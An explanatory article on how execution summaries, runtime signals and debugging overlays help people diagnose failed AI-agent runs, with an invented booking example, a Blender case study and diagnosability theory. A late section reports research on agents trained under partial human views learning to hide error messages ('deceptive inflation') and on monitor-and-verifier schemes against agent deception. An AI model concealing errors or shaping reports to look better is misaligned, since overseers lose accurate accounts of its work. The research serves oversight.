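# Execution summaries, runtime signals and debugging overlays for human oversight of AI agents

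## What a person can see of an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a file editor. Someone who gives work to an agent usually gets back a result and a short closing message. A full record of the run often exists too, but it is long and technical. Execution summaries, runtime signals and debugging overlays show more of the run than the closing message and less than the full record, so that when a task goes wrong, a person can find out why without debugging it themselves. It is still unclear how well they do this.

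### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

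Harnesses also cap the number of steps, the cost and the waiting time, and many confine the agent's commands to a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do limited damage. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to involve a person: ask for approval before each consequential action, show the results for review afterwards, or let the agent run and interrupt it only when a risk signal appears. In all three, the person decides based on what the harness shows on the screen.

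After a run, a person could in principle look at five things: the result they asked for, such as a booking, picture or changed program; the agent's messages, from its stated plan to its closing report; the log, which is the record of events that software writes as they happen; the code the agent wrote and the code it ran; and the state of the environment, meaning the files, database entries and reservations as they stand once the agent stops. These can be inconsistent with one another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking in its last message, although success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

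The agent writes its plan and its closing report, but the harness writes the log, adding an entry each time the agent makes a call (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*). A reader can therefore check the agent's account against a record that the agent did not write. A trace goes further than a plain log by ordering and linking the events of one run, so that a reader can follow which step led to which. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes it as a tree, with the run at the top and the model calls and tool calls nested underneath. Researchers also use the terms "trajectory" and "transcript", which usually mean the log plus the agent's own text.

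### An invented run

Suppose a person asks an agent for a meeting room with a video screen, for eight people, on Thursday at 14:00. The harness gives the agent two tools, one that searches for rooms and one that books them. The log of this invented run is short:

| Time | Tool call | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Search: Thursday 14:00, eight seats | Birch (screen), Elm (no screen) |
| 10:02:11 | Book Birch | None within 30 seconds: timeout |
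| 10:02:43 | Book Birch | Refusal: room not free |
| 10:02:46 | Book Elm | Confirmation |

The agent then writes: "Birch was taken, so I have booked Elm for Thursday at 14:00."

The booking system had accepted the first request for Birch, but its reply was lost. The second attempt failed because the agent had already reserved the room. The user now holds two rooms and will meet in the one without a screen. The closing message is accurate, since Birch was taken, but anyone who reads it will assume a colleague had booked it first.

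### The result alone, or everything

Output-only review means judging an agent's work from the finished result. Here the person opens the calendar and sees Elm, Thursday, 14:00. That takes a few seconds and no technical skill, and a person who knows the building will notice that Elm has no screen. But they can't tell from the entry why the agent booked Elm. The agent might have dropped the requirement, a colleague might really have had Birch, or the search tool might have held an outdated list of equipment.

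Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, distinguish the logic of the code, the state of the program while it runs, and the visible output. Many different faults in the logic or state lead to the same output, so a reviewer who sees only the output can name the symptom but often not the cause. In their case, an agent built 3D scenes for a reviewer who saw only the pictures. Some faults don't reach the output at all, such as the spare reservation for Birch, which will stay hidden until somebody else wants the room. AAIF warns that a run can return a clean status and no errors even though the agent called the wrong tool or worked from stale data.

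Source inspection, which means reading the code and the full logs, would show what happened, and with four log entries it would be quick. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) puts long real runs at over a hundred thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

Researchers who build test sets of failed runs need people to label the faults, and they have measured how long it takes to read a run. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three specialists with between five and more than ten years' experience annotated 289 runs of systems in which several agents work together. A run of 33 steps on average took each of them about 31 minutes, and a run of 8 steps about 14. The annotation took about 346 hours in total. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps; at the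 same pace, a run of 200 steps would take about three hours.

In an earlier project of the same kind, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours finding the responsible agent and the decisive step, and they were still unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When an agent had searched the web, the record was sometimes not enough, and the annotators had to visit the same sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. Developers in *DiLLS* (2026), a study of how people diagnose such systems, said that piecing a run together from raw logs was time-consuming and mentally demanding, and several had trouble deciding where to look first.

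These figures probably overstate the effort needed for a quick, workable diagnosis, since labeling a test set requires more care than everyday oversight. But the person who wanted a meeting room lacks the annotators' expertise.

### Three kinds of intermediate layer

An intermediate layer is any display that shows more of the execution than the result but less than the full code and logs. Wang and Wang introduced the idea as "intermediate observability layers" and proposed three kinds.

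An execution summary is a short account of the steps of a run. If the agent writes it about its own work, it is a self-report, like the message about Birch and Elm. Another model or a program with fixed rules could also write it from the log. For this run, the program might produce: "One search. Three booking attempts: Birch (timeout), Birch (refusal), Elm (confirmation)." That version is clumsier than the agent's message but more useful, because it shows that the agent tried Birch twice and got no response the first time. AAIF recommends generating the summary from the trace rather than from the model's own account. Self-reports of long runs call for extra caution because, as Bolin explains, Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version when it outgrows the amount of text the model can take in. The model may therefore write its closing message from a condensed version of its own work.

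Runtime signals are events recorded during a run, such as a retry, a timeout or a broken constraint, that the display shows the person. The room booking includes all three: a timeout on the first request for Birch, a retry of the same request, and a broken constraint, because the user asked for a screen and Elm has none. The constraint signal appears only if someone has written the requirement in a form that software can check. The timeout is the best clue to the cause, but the person would also see a timeout if the request had never arrived.

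A debugging overlay shows program state on or beside the result. In this case it could be the ordinary calendar for Thursday with a label on Birch at 14:00 that reads "Held by this agent since 10:02:12." The reservation was made one second after the agent's first request, so that request must have gone through despite the timeout.

The example favors the overlay because someone had already decided that the calendar should show who holds each room and since when. A designer who expected other faults would have picked other fields. For every intermediate layer, designers must choose what to show before anyone knows what will go wrong. Wang and Wang expected the layers to narrow but not close the gap between what people see and what the system did.

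*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could answer questions about coding runs from different amounts of the record. The model scored 52.0% from the agents' accumulated reports (about 6,600 characters on average), 73.6% from everything that had appeared in the terminal (about 25,500 characters), and 92.7% from the full recorded context. The model read all the text it received, but a person who skims would probably recover less from the longer versions.

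### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Detection means noticing that something went wrong. Diagnosis means finding which step or condition caused the failure. Repair means changing something so that the failure goes away, in this run or in later ones. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, separates these tasks because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A monitor can flag a run as abnormal without showing where the trouble started. Finding the right location does not by itself explain the failure or show that a proposed change would fix it.

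In the room booking, detection means noticing that Elm has no screen. Diagnosis means working out that the first request for Birch succeeded even though the reply never arrived, and that the agent then repeated the request without checking for a reservation. To repair the error, the user can cancel Elm and keep Birch for Thursday's meeting. To prevent a recurrence, someone has to change the agent's instructions or the harness so that a lookup follows every timeout.

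Diagnosis is usually the hard part with agents, because the cause of a failure and its first visible symptom can be many steps apart. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. A signal that fires at step 50 helps a person detect the failure but may lead them to look for its cause in the wrong place.

Wang and Wang wanted intermediate layers to support diagnosis "without fully shifting debugging responsibility back to the human". In practice, the person looks at the displays and names the step or condition at fault, precisely enough for the agent or a developer to act on it, but does not read code, step through the program or write the fix. For example, "Your first booking of Birch went through" is precise enough, whereas an agent told only "The room has no screen" may well try Birch again and get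 the same refusal.

The boundary between using an intermediate layer and source inspection is not perfectly sharp. AAIF advises reviewers to start from the run summary, then look at the shape of the trace, and open only the one or two steps that seem wrong. A person who reads two log entries because a display pointed to them is still using an intermediate layer, but if they have to search the whole log for those entries, they are doing source inspection, however the log is displayed.

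### Written reasoning and internal activity

These displays are easy to confuse with two other sources of insight into agents: the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they respond, and tools that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) distinguishes the outcome of a tool call, which is evidence about an action, from a written rationale, which states an approach, and an activation, which records an internal state.

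A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, and users do not always get to see that reasoning. The sample record that Bolin prints contains a short summary of it, with the rest encrypted. Tools that read activations need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not normally have. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) therefore puts model internals on their own level, but it groups written reasoning with tool calls because an outside observer can monitor both. That grouping is too coarse for someone looking for a cause, because the harness records the tool calls while the model writes the reasoning itself.

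Neither source would have explained the meeting room failure. The reply went missing in the booking system, outside the model, so the model's reasoning could at most have contained a mistaken guess about who had Birch. If the agent had instead ignored the request for a screen, a runtime signal would have shown the broken constraint, but the cause would have been inside the model, which logs don't record.

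### Kinds of evidence

Two questions apply to all the evidence on intermediate layers. The first is whether people can use these layers to find the cause of a failure without debugging it themselves, and the second is how much of what the system did remains hidden from them. No single kind of study answers both.

A case study follows one failure closely, which raises the question of whether the reviewer's limited view explains that failure. Theory can establish when an added signal identifies one cause and when several causes would still look alike. Technical measurements compare what recording software captures with what the system did, and any display that relies on the recording is limited to what the software captured. Researchers can use logs of real sessions to measure how much of an agent's work its self-report mentions.

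Experiments with people give the most direct evidence on whether summaries and overlays help. They test whether developers who have a summary or an overlay find the faulty step more often than developers who have the raw log, and whether people who check an agent's result catch more errors or only feel more confident. Tests with models check whether software can pick out the faulty step from the record, because a display that highlights the wrong step could mislead the person using it. Interviews and incident reports show whether busy people look at such displays at all, and what they miss when they do.

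## A case study: an agent whose reviewer saw only the picture

Wang and Wang proposed intermediate layers after an agent failed at one small job thirty times. Their short workshop paper, from March 2026, describes a setup meant to minimize the reviewer's work. The reviewer commented on what was wrong with the pictures and never looked at code.

The agent's job was to build a scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program that can run scripts. The scene needed a house in the middle, two or three trees, and one or two cars. The agent received these objects ready-made, so it only had to write a script to import them, give them plausible sizes and place them.

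### The setup and the results

The agent starts with an empty library of functions and has to fill it. Wang and Wang call this "earned autonomy", because a function enters the library only after a person has approved what it produced. In each cycle, a coding agent writes a script, and a second agent runs it and renders the scene as a picture in Blender. The evaluator comments on the picture. A third agent then adds the functions that passed review to the library, where the coding agent can use them in the next cycle. Each cycle contains several runs, all with the same library. In one example, the library holds 15 functions in the second cycle.

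The evaluator judged each picture by four criteria: whether all the objects were there, whether they stood on the ground, whether they kept clear of one another, and whether their sizes were plausible. Only a run that met all four counted as a full success. To find the source of the failures, Wang and Wang gave four groups of runs different instructions:

| Group | Instructions | Amount of work | Outcome |
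|---|---|---|---|
| A | General goals for the scene | 2 cycles of 5 runs | 0 of 10 full successes |
| B | Numerical constraints and ranges for scale | 2 cycles of 5 runs | 0 of 10 full successes |
| C | Specific algorithms, including one for collision checks | 2 cycles of 5 runs | 0 of 10 full successes |
| D | A rule about the code: leave the ground plane out of collision checks | 3 separate tests | Convergence within 3 cycles in every test |

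Every run in groups A to C failed the collision criterion, although runs regularly met the other three. More detailed instructions made no difference. In group D, the early failures were small errors of scale or position that later disappeared.

In all four groups, the agent wrote functions for clearing the scene, importing objects and setting up lights that closely resembled human-written versions. Wang and Wang take this as evidence that the agent could program well enough and was limited by the feedback. But clearing a scene is much easier than placing objects without collisions, which is where the agent failed. Group D is better evidence of its ability, because there it wrote placement code that worked.

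### How one fault replaced another

The clearest example comes from group C, whose instructions required a collision check against "all mesh objects in the scene". A mesh is a surface made of small flat faces. Both the house and the ground plane, the flat sheet on which everything stands, are meshes. The instructions specified that the check use a bounding volume hierarchy (BVH), which wraps an object's faces in nested boxes so that software can quickly find where two objects meet.

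Wang and Wang follow the agent through three consecutive runs:

1. The agent checked each new object against every mesh, including the ground. A tree that stands on the ground touches it, so the check rejected every position. The script ran out of time before it had placed any trees or cars. The evaluator saw that objects were missing and commented on that.
2. The agent rewrote the code that imports and places objects. The trees and cars now appeared, but the new version no longer checked for collisions with the house, and objects overlapped. The evaluator commented on the overlap.
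3. The agent went back to checking against every mesh. The ground blocked every position again, and the script timed out as it had in the first run.

The working version ignores the ground and checks the house. The evaluator's two comments were accurate, but neither suggested that version. Trees could also be missing from the picture because the file name was wrong, the import failed or they were outside the camera's view.

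Wang and Wang don't mention what happened to the ground plane in the second run. The agent must have stopped checking against it, or placement would have timed out again. If so, the agent already had half of the right fix and discarded it because of the comment about overlap.

### The feedback paradox and the proposed way out

Wang and Wang attribute the failure to the length of the causal chain. The code included the ground in the check, which caused a timeout, which left objects missing. When a visible fault has one direct cause in the code, a comment on the picture may be enough, but with a longer chain the agent has to guess at the cause. They call the result a "feedback paradox": low-effort feedback doesn't lead to a working scene, so the person has to inspect the code to give feedback that does, even though the setup was supposed to spare them that work.

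*SimWorlds* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that pictures of Blender scenes hide this kind of fault. It compared two systems that build moving scenes. A vision model given five frames of each scene rated the systems about equally, at 0.82 and 0.78. The gap was much larger, 0.87 against 0.67, when a program read Blender's internal state to measure how often the scenes used the right physical mechanism. For example, a tablecloth can drape because Blender simulates the cloth or because a script bends it into shape, and the video looks the same either way.

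The paradox holds only if there is nothing between the picture and the code, the gap that intermediate layers are meant to fill. Wang and Wang mention collision retries and timeouts as possible runtime signals. They didn't build any such layers, but we can work out what some would have shown in the first run of group C.

With a timeout signal, the evaluator would have known that the script ran out of time, which makes a wrong file name unlikely but leaves a slow import possible. A count of collision retries would have suggested a placement problem, but neither signal would have identified the ground as the cause. A line such as "Tree 1: every position blocked by Ground" would have done so, as would an overlay that colored the blocking object red. The script could have recorded this with little extra work, because the overlap function in Blender's *BVHTree Utilities (mathutils.bvhtree)* compares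 two hierarchies and returns the pairs of elements that overlap. But the script's designer would have had to choose to record the blocking object as well as the number of retries.

### Why group D is not a test of the proposal

With an intermediate layer, the person has to find the cause from the display before the agent can fix it. Group D skipped that step because its instructions already identified the ground plane as the problem. Someone had worked that out, presumably by reading the code, and Wang and Wang don't report how long it took. They describe group D as a diagnostic probe, not a general solution, and leave intermediate layers to future work.

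The groups also had unequal chances, because groups A to C stopped after two cycles while group D had up to three. It's unclear in which cycle group D's tests first succeeded, and if it was the third, the other groups never had that cycle. A third cycle probably wouldn't have made them succeed, since they were still failing on collisions after ten runs each, whereas group D had only minor errors from the start. But ten runs are too few to be sure. Even if the runs were independent, an agent that succeeds 26% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing all ten. These runs shared a library, so they may not have been independent.

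The instructions for group C are a bigger problem. One criterion required the trees and cars to stand on the ground, but the instructions called for a check that rejected anything touching the ground, so no placement could satisfy both. In the first run, the agent did what the instructions asked, so the rule in group D corrected a mistake in the task as much as it supplied knowledge about the code. A reviewer who reread the instructions might have found the mistake without any display. Liu and colleagues avoid this conflict by listing in advance which objects should touch. Their checker then confirms that those pairs touch and that no other pair intersects.

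Bad instructions can't explain every collision failure, because groups A and B failed on collisions too, and the call to check "all mesh objects" belonged to group C. But Wang and Wang don't follow a run from group A or B step by step, so the agent may have made a different mistake in those groups. Every run failed on collisions, which is odd because some runs contained no trees or cars that could collide. Perhaps the evaluator counted checks that timed out as failures.

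Wang and Wang acknowledge that their study had one evaluator, one task and one family of models, Claude. Another evaluator might have written "the trees are missing, and last time they overlapped the house", which would have given the agent both requirements at once. Models have also changed since. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current models on 3D tasks in November. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73 out of 100 on Blender scenes built from a written description, and the best model scored 80. Those scores don't show whether a current agent would still get stuck on the ground plane, because the benchmark has no human reviewer who comments on each attempt. Collisions remain difficult for current models, which averaged 21 out of 100 on keeping moving parts clear of other objects in the benchmark's interactive worlds.

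### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Wang and Wang observe that the agent treated each comment as an isolated correction, and they blame the evaluator's limited view. An agent that had forgotten its previous change would behave the same way. Wang and Wang don't describe how comments and earlier versions of the code passed from one run to the next, so forgetting remains a possible cause.

Models do keep undoing their own changes when they can't see their own history. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small, older models repeatedly look for bugs in the same program, showing them only the current code each time. The models often added and removed the same changes, and sometimes the program alternated between correct and incorrect versions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time, it broke a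 working program in 29% of steps and repaired a broken one in 6%. No reviewer was involved, so a reviewer's limited view can't have caused these results.

More precise feedback doesn't necessarily stop the alternation either. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied models that wrote configuration files for cloud services and received error messages from automatic checkers to act on. These messages were far more specific than a comment on a picture, but in 28.5% of 5,968 repair histories at least one security check still switched back and forth between pass and fail. The models dated from 2024, and the feedback didn't distinguish newly failing checks from those that had failed all along. Agyekum and Santos suggest marking the newly failing ones, which would also be useful in a display for people.

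If forgetting is the main problem, one remedy needs no display. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models a series of eight requests on each of 542 programming tasks. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, later changes broke something that had worked. The researchers then reran the earlier tests after every change and, if one failed, had the model try again from the last version that passed. This helped all six models and raised the quality of DeepSeek-V3's final code from 75.8% to 87.9%.

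In the Blender task, a check of this kind would have caught the swap between missing and overlapping objects. It would not have provided the fix, because neither version was good enough to go back to. Group D shows that the right piece of information was enough to find the fix, but an agent that remembered both comments and both versions might have found it without that information.

### The experiment that is missing

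A direct test would keep the agent, the instructions and the number of cycles the same and change only what the evaluator sees. The evaluators would be people who had never read the code. Some would get only the picture, others would also get a summary, runtime signals or an overlay, and a last group would get the full code and logs. The researchers would record whether each evaluator named the right cause, how long that took, and whether the agent then produced a working scene. A group like D, in which the agent receives the diagnosis directly, would show the best result any display could achieve.

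Two additions would address the other weaknesses. Half of the agents in each group should see all earlier comments and versions of the code, which would separate the effects of forgetting from those of the evaluator's limited view. The tasks should also contain several faults that the display designers don't know about. Otherwise a display designed with the ground plane in mind would look better than it is.

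As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment or a replication of the original study. Liu and colleagues come close in Blender, but they gave the program state to other agents instead of a person. Xu and colleagues cite the case study only as part of the motivation for their work.

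## Theory: when an added signal identifies a cause

Wang and Wang point out that many different faults can produce the same picture. Stating this precisely shows what an extra signal must do to help someone find a cause.

### Displays that merge different causes

A display works like a function that maps everything that happened in a run to what the person sees. If the display leaves things out, many different runs can produce the same view. A person can identify the cause of a failure from that view only if every run that could have produced it has the same cause. If two of those runs have different causes, even a skilled and patient person can't tell from the display which cause is right.

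A new signal divides runs that used to look alike into smaller groups. It helps diagnosis only if runs with different causes end up in different groups. Showing the start time of each run, for example, would create many groups, but each would still contain runs with every cause.

The same limit applies to repairs. *AID* (2026), which deals with models of AI infrastructure, proves that if the records can't distinguish two systems that respond differently to the same change, any single prediction of the response from those records is wrong for at least one of them. Someone who sees only that trees are missing can't tell whether taking the ground plane out of the collision check will fix the problem, because that would address one possible cause but not a file that failed to load.

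*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) contains 108 pairs of runs that look alike but whose faults began in different places. In each run, a simulated agent system had to update one record, and the researchers planted a reference to the wrong record in one of nine components. Several steps later, the system followed that reference and updated the wrong record, and a final check detected the mismatch. When Zhu and Pu hid the references that the components had chosen, the two logs in each pair became identical. A model that always gives the same answer to the same log could then be right for at most half of the runs. The five language models they tested never named the right step.

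Detecting a failure takes much less information than finding its cause. Zhu and Pu also cut the records down to fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two standards for recording what software does. The models still detected failures with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms) of at least 99.5%, but they found the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full record, their accuracy at finding that step ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%, so a reader can miss the cause even when the record has enough information to identify it.

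### Four causes of missing trees

Suppose trees are missing from a scene and four causes are equally likely: the ground plane is in the collision list, the scene is too crowded, the file with the trees did not load, or the trees are outside the camera's view. If the ground plane or crowding is the cause, the script looks for a free spot until it times out. Otherwise it finishes normally.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely options give one bit of uncertainty, and four give two bits. A person who sees only the picture therefore has two bits of uncertainty and can assign the ground plane a probability of only 1/4.

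If the display also shows timeouts, a timeout narrows the possible causes to the ground plane and crowding, while a normal finish narrows them to the file and the camera. One bit of uncertainty remains in either case. When the ground plane is the true cause, its probability rises to 1/2.

Next, the display also names the object that blocked the trees. After a timeout, this name identifies the cause, because the blocking object is either the ground or something else, such as the house. Without a timeout, there is no blocking object to name, so one bit of uncertainty remains. The two situations are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

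| What the person sees | Average uncertainty | Probability of the ground plane, when it is the cause | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Picture and timeouts | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Picture, timeouts and blocking object | 0.5 bits | 1 | 3/4 |

Naming the blocking object identifies the cause in the ground plane case, but it doesn't help distinguish a missing file from a badly aimed camera. A list of loaded files would do that. The name also makes the timeout signal redundant, because a blocking object appears only when there is a timeout. Designers therefore can't find the value of a set of signals by measuring each one separately and adding the results.

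Real signals are often less reliable. If a failed file load also causes a timeout half the time, a timeout leaves three possible causes, and the ground plane's probability rises only to 2/5. Showing timeouts then reduces the average uncertainty to about 1.3 bits instead of 1.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) defines an "observability gap" as the share of the uncertainty about a cause that remains after observation. The gap is 1 − I(O;C)/H(C), where H(C) is the initial uncertainty about the cause and I(O;C) is the amount by which the observations reduce it. In the tree example, the gap is 1 with the picture alone, 0.5 with timeouts and 0.25 with the blocking object as well. A small gap doesn't guarantee a repair. In the paper's experiments with language models, when the relevant measurements were visible, the success rate of the models' explanations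 was 30 percentage points higher than that of their actions.

### Faults that stay hidden however long you watch

In the tree example, the person looks once, after the run. During a run, evidence of a fault can also appear later, as more events come in. Control engineers have studied this problem using discrete-event systems, which move from one state to another when events occur. Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for these systems in 1995. In their approach, failures are events that an observer can't see directly and has to infer from the events they can see (Sampath et al., 1998, *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*).

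A system is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after any fault, the observer can be certain that the fault occurred. According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system is not diagnosable if, however long the observer waits after the fault, some faulty run and some fault-free run still produce the same observations. Diagnosability in this sense is closer to detecting a fault than to finding its cause. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) uses the word "isolatable" for systems in which the observer can also identify the type of fault.

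Consider an invented agent that checks a website every minute and reports "OK". At some point its connection may fail silently, and from then on it repeats a saved answer. A finite automaton, which lists a system's states and the events that connect them, needs only four states for this agent:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1, normal | Query the website | 2 |
| 2, normal | Report "OK" | 1 |
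| 1, normal | Connection fails (the fault) | 3 |
| 3, faulty | Load the saved answer | 4 |
| 4, faulty | Report "OK" | 3 |

If the display shows only the reports, a healthy run and a faulty run both look like an endless series of "OK". The person could watch for days without learning of the fault, so the system is not diagnosable. Showing the queries as well makes it diagnosable, because a healthy run alternates between queries and reports, while the first report after the fault has no query before it. Showing when the agent loads the saved answer would also work, but showing an event that occurs in both loops would not.

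The repair depends on an accurate model of the agent. If a healthy agent sometimes reuses a recent answer to save time, a report without a query no longer proves a fault.

To test for diagnosability, Sampath and colleagues build a "diagnoser", which tracks every state the system could be in, given the events so far. In a small example from FAU, a German university, one occurrence of an event leaves both a normal and a faulty state possible, and only a second occurrence in a row proves the failure. With the website agent, too, the connection may have just failed after each report, and the next visible event shows whether it did.

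### Choosing the fewest events to show

Showing every event makes a system as diagnosable as it can be, but the person must then read the whole log. A designer would rather show the smallest set of events that keeps the system diagnosable. Checking whether a particular set does this is fairly easy. The 1995 test can take exponential time, but *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) describes later tests that take polynomial time, which grows far more slowly as systems get larger. Finding the smallest set is much harder, because 20 kinds of events already allow more than a million sets. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

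A designer can settle for a set of events that may not be the smallest possible, but from which no event can be removed without making the system undiagnosable. *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation* (Jiang, Kumar and Garcia, 2003) studies this kind of optimum. One way to find such a set is to start with all the events and try removing them one by one, putting an event back whenever the system is not diagnosable without it. Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz likewise argue that an approximate answer is often good enough in the related problem of choosing sensors for a controller.

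A signal's level of detail also matters. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) covers cases in which the observer knows that one of two events occurred but not which one. Similarly, someone reading a timeout message that doesn't name the operation can't tell which operation timed out.

A display can also change during the run. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) describes a system in which an observer needs two events to detect a fault, but has to watch for the second only after seeing the first. Switching on one sensor at a time halves the energy used. A display for people could similarly save attention by naming the blocking object only after a timeout. In the tree example, this would lose no information.

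All these methods need a complete model of what the system can do, and nobody has one for an agent built on a language model. The harness is easier to model because its retries and timeouts follow fixed rules. *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable* (2026) uses checks on a limited sample of runs to decide whether agent traces can support a diagnosis, but doesn't offer a general theorem.

### When an agent learns from a partial view

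Developers also use human feedback to train agents, so a person's partial view of a run can affect how an agent behaves in later runs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and training rewards the behavior they prefer. In the paper's model, the person sees only part of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Training therefore favors the agent whose runs look best to that person, even if another agent's runs are better.

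Call an agent's true average value J and its apparent average value J_obs. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates runs and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training produces an agent that looks better than the best possible agent but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. The person therefore overestimates the trained agent more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation" and reduced underestimation "overjustification", because the agent has given up real value to make a better impression. They prove that at least one must occur if the same run always produces the same view.

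In both of their main examples, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. In the deceptive inflation example, the agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can look the same as one it never attempted. If the person rarely suspects a hidden error, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In the overjustification example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can turn on detailed logging that the person would rather not see. If the person is too suspicious when no message appears, training favors turning on the detailed logging. A display that showed success in one line would remove the reason for that logging.

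Lang and colleagues then assumed that developers know exactly how the person interprets each view. Even then, unlimited feedback can leave some uncertainty about the person's values. If two outcomes always look the same, the person's choices reveal only the average value they place on the two, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In the hidden-error example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback can't rule out that the person wants them suppressed. The feedback leaves no such ambiguity in the logging example. In four simulations, standard training never found the best behavior. Training that took the partial view into account found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck.

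The model assumes that people calculate expected values over whole sequences of events, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. It also leaves out cases where the agent tells the person what it did, so the theorem doesn't cover self-reports. Wang and Wang's evaluator had a different problem. The comments on the pictures were accurate, but the pictures didn't show the cause, which can happen even when a view is good enough to grade the result.

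Lang and Forré (2025) extend the model in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replacing beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. They point out that someone who sees the full run may still misjudge a feature, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. Showing the full record therefore closes the gap only for a reader who can understand it.

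In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have software read the record instead. A monitor model examines the full run and reports any deception. A verifier then checks the report and penalizes the agent for confirmed deception. If the verifier is perfect and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving, the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate in every equilibrium of their game. The proof also assumes that one of the best possible agents is honest.

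The verifier can make some mistakes without breaking this guarantee. A correct report outscores an incorrect one by at least a fixed margin, so errors smaller than half that margin can't reverse their order. The penalties must still be large enough to deter deception. In role-playing tasks with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception. But the monitor can prove only deception that left evidence in the record.

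### Why a summary cannot add to the log

A summary computed from the log alone can't hold more information about the run than the log does. If two runs leave identical logs, the summarizer gets the same input for both, so its summary can't show which run took place, however capable the summarizing model is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses the same principle to define one signal as at most as informative as another if someone could generate the first from the second without knowing the true state.

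A summarizing model can add general knowledge, such as that a booking may succeed even though the reply times out. This may help the reader interpret the log, but it isn't new evidence about the run. An overlay can add evidence if it draws on a source other than the log. In the meeting room example, the calendar showed when the agent's reservation began, which wasn't in the log. A self-report may also go beyond the log if the agent draws on reasoning that the harness didn't record, but the reader can't check those parts against the log.

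A summary can still help, because readers with limited time don't absorb everything in a log. Suppose a log has 200 entries, only one of them reveals the cause, and the reader has time for 20. If they pick entries at random, they find the right one 10% of the time. If a 20-line summary includes it 60% of the time, they are six times as likely to see it, even though the summary contains less information than the log. A reader who searches for error messages would probably beat 10%, so the summary would need to beat that higher rate to be worthwhile.

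Emmons and colleagues show that withholding information can be the best policy. If a person makes more mistakes when they see everything, an assistant that shares their goals may do better to give them less. But a summarizer that hasn't identified the cause of a failure can easily leave out the entry that reveals it.

### Unknown causes, unrecorded events and attention

In the tree example, the ground plane's probability reaches 1 only because the list of four causes is assumed to be complete. Suppose the collision check ignores trees that only touch the ground, but a mistake in the file makes every tree sink into the ground. The script would time out and report the ground as the blocking object, and the person would be certain of the wrong cause. The calculation in bits doesn't reveal this error, because it measures uncertainty only among the listed causes.

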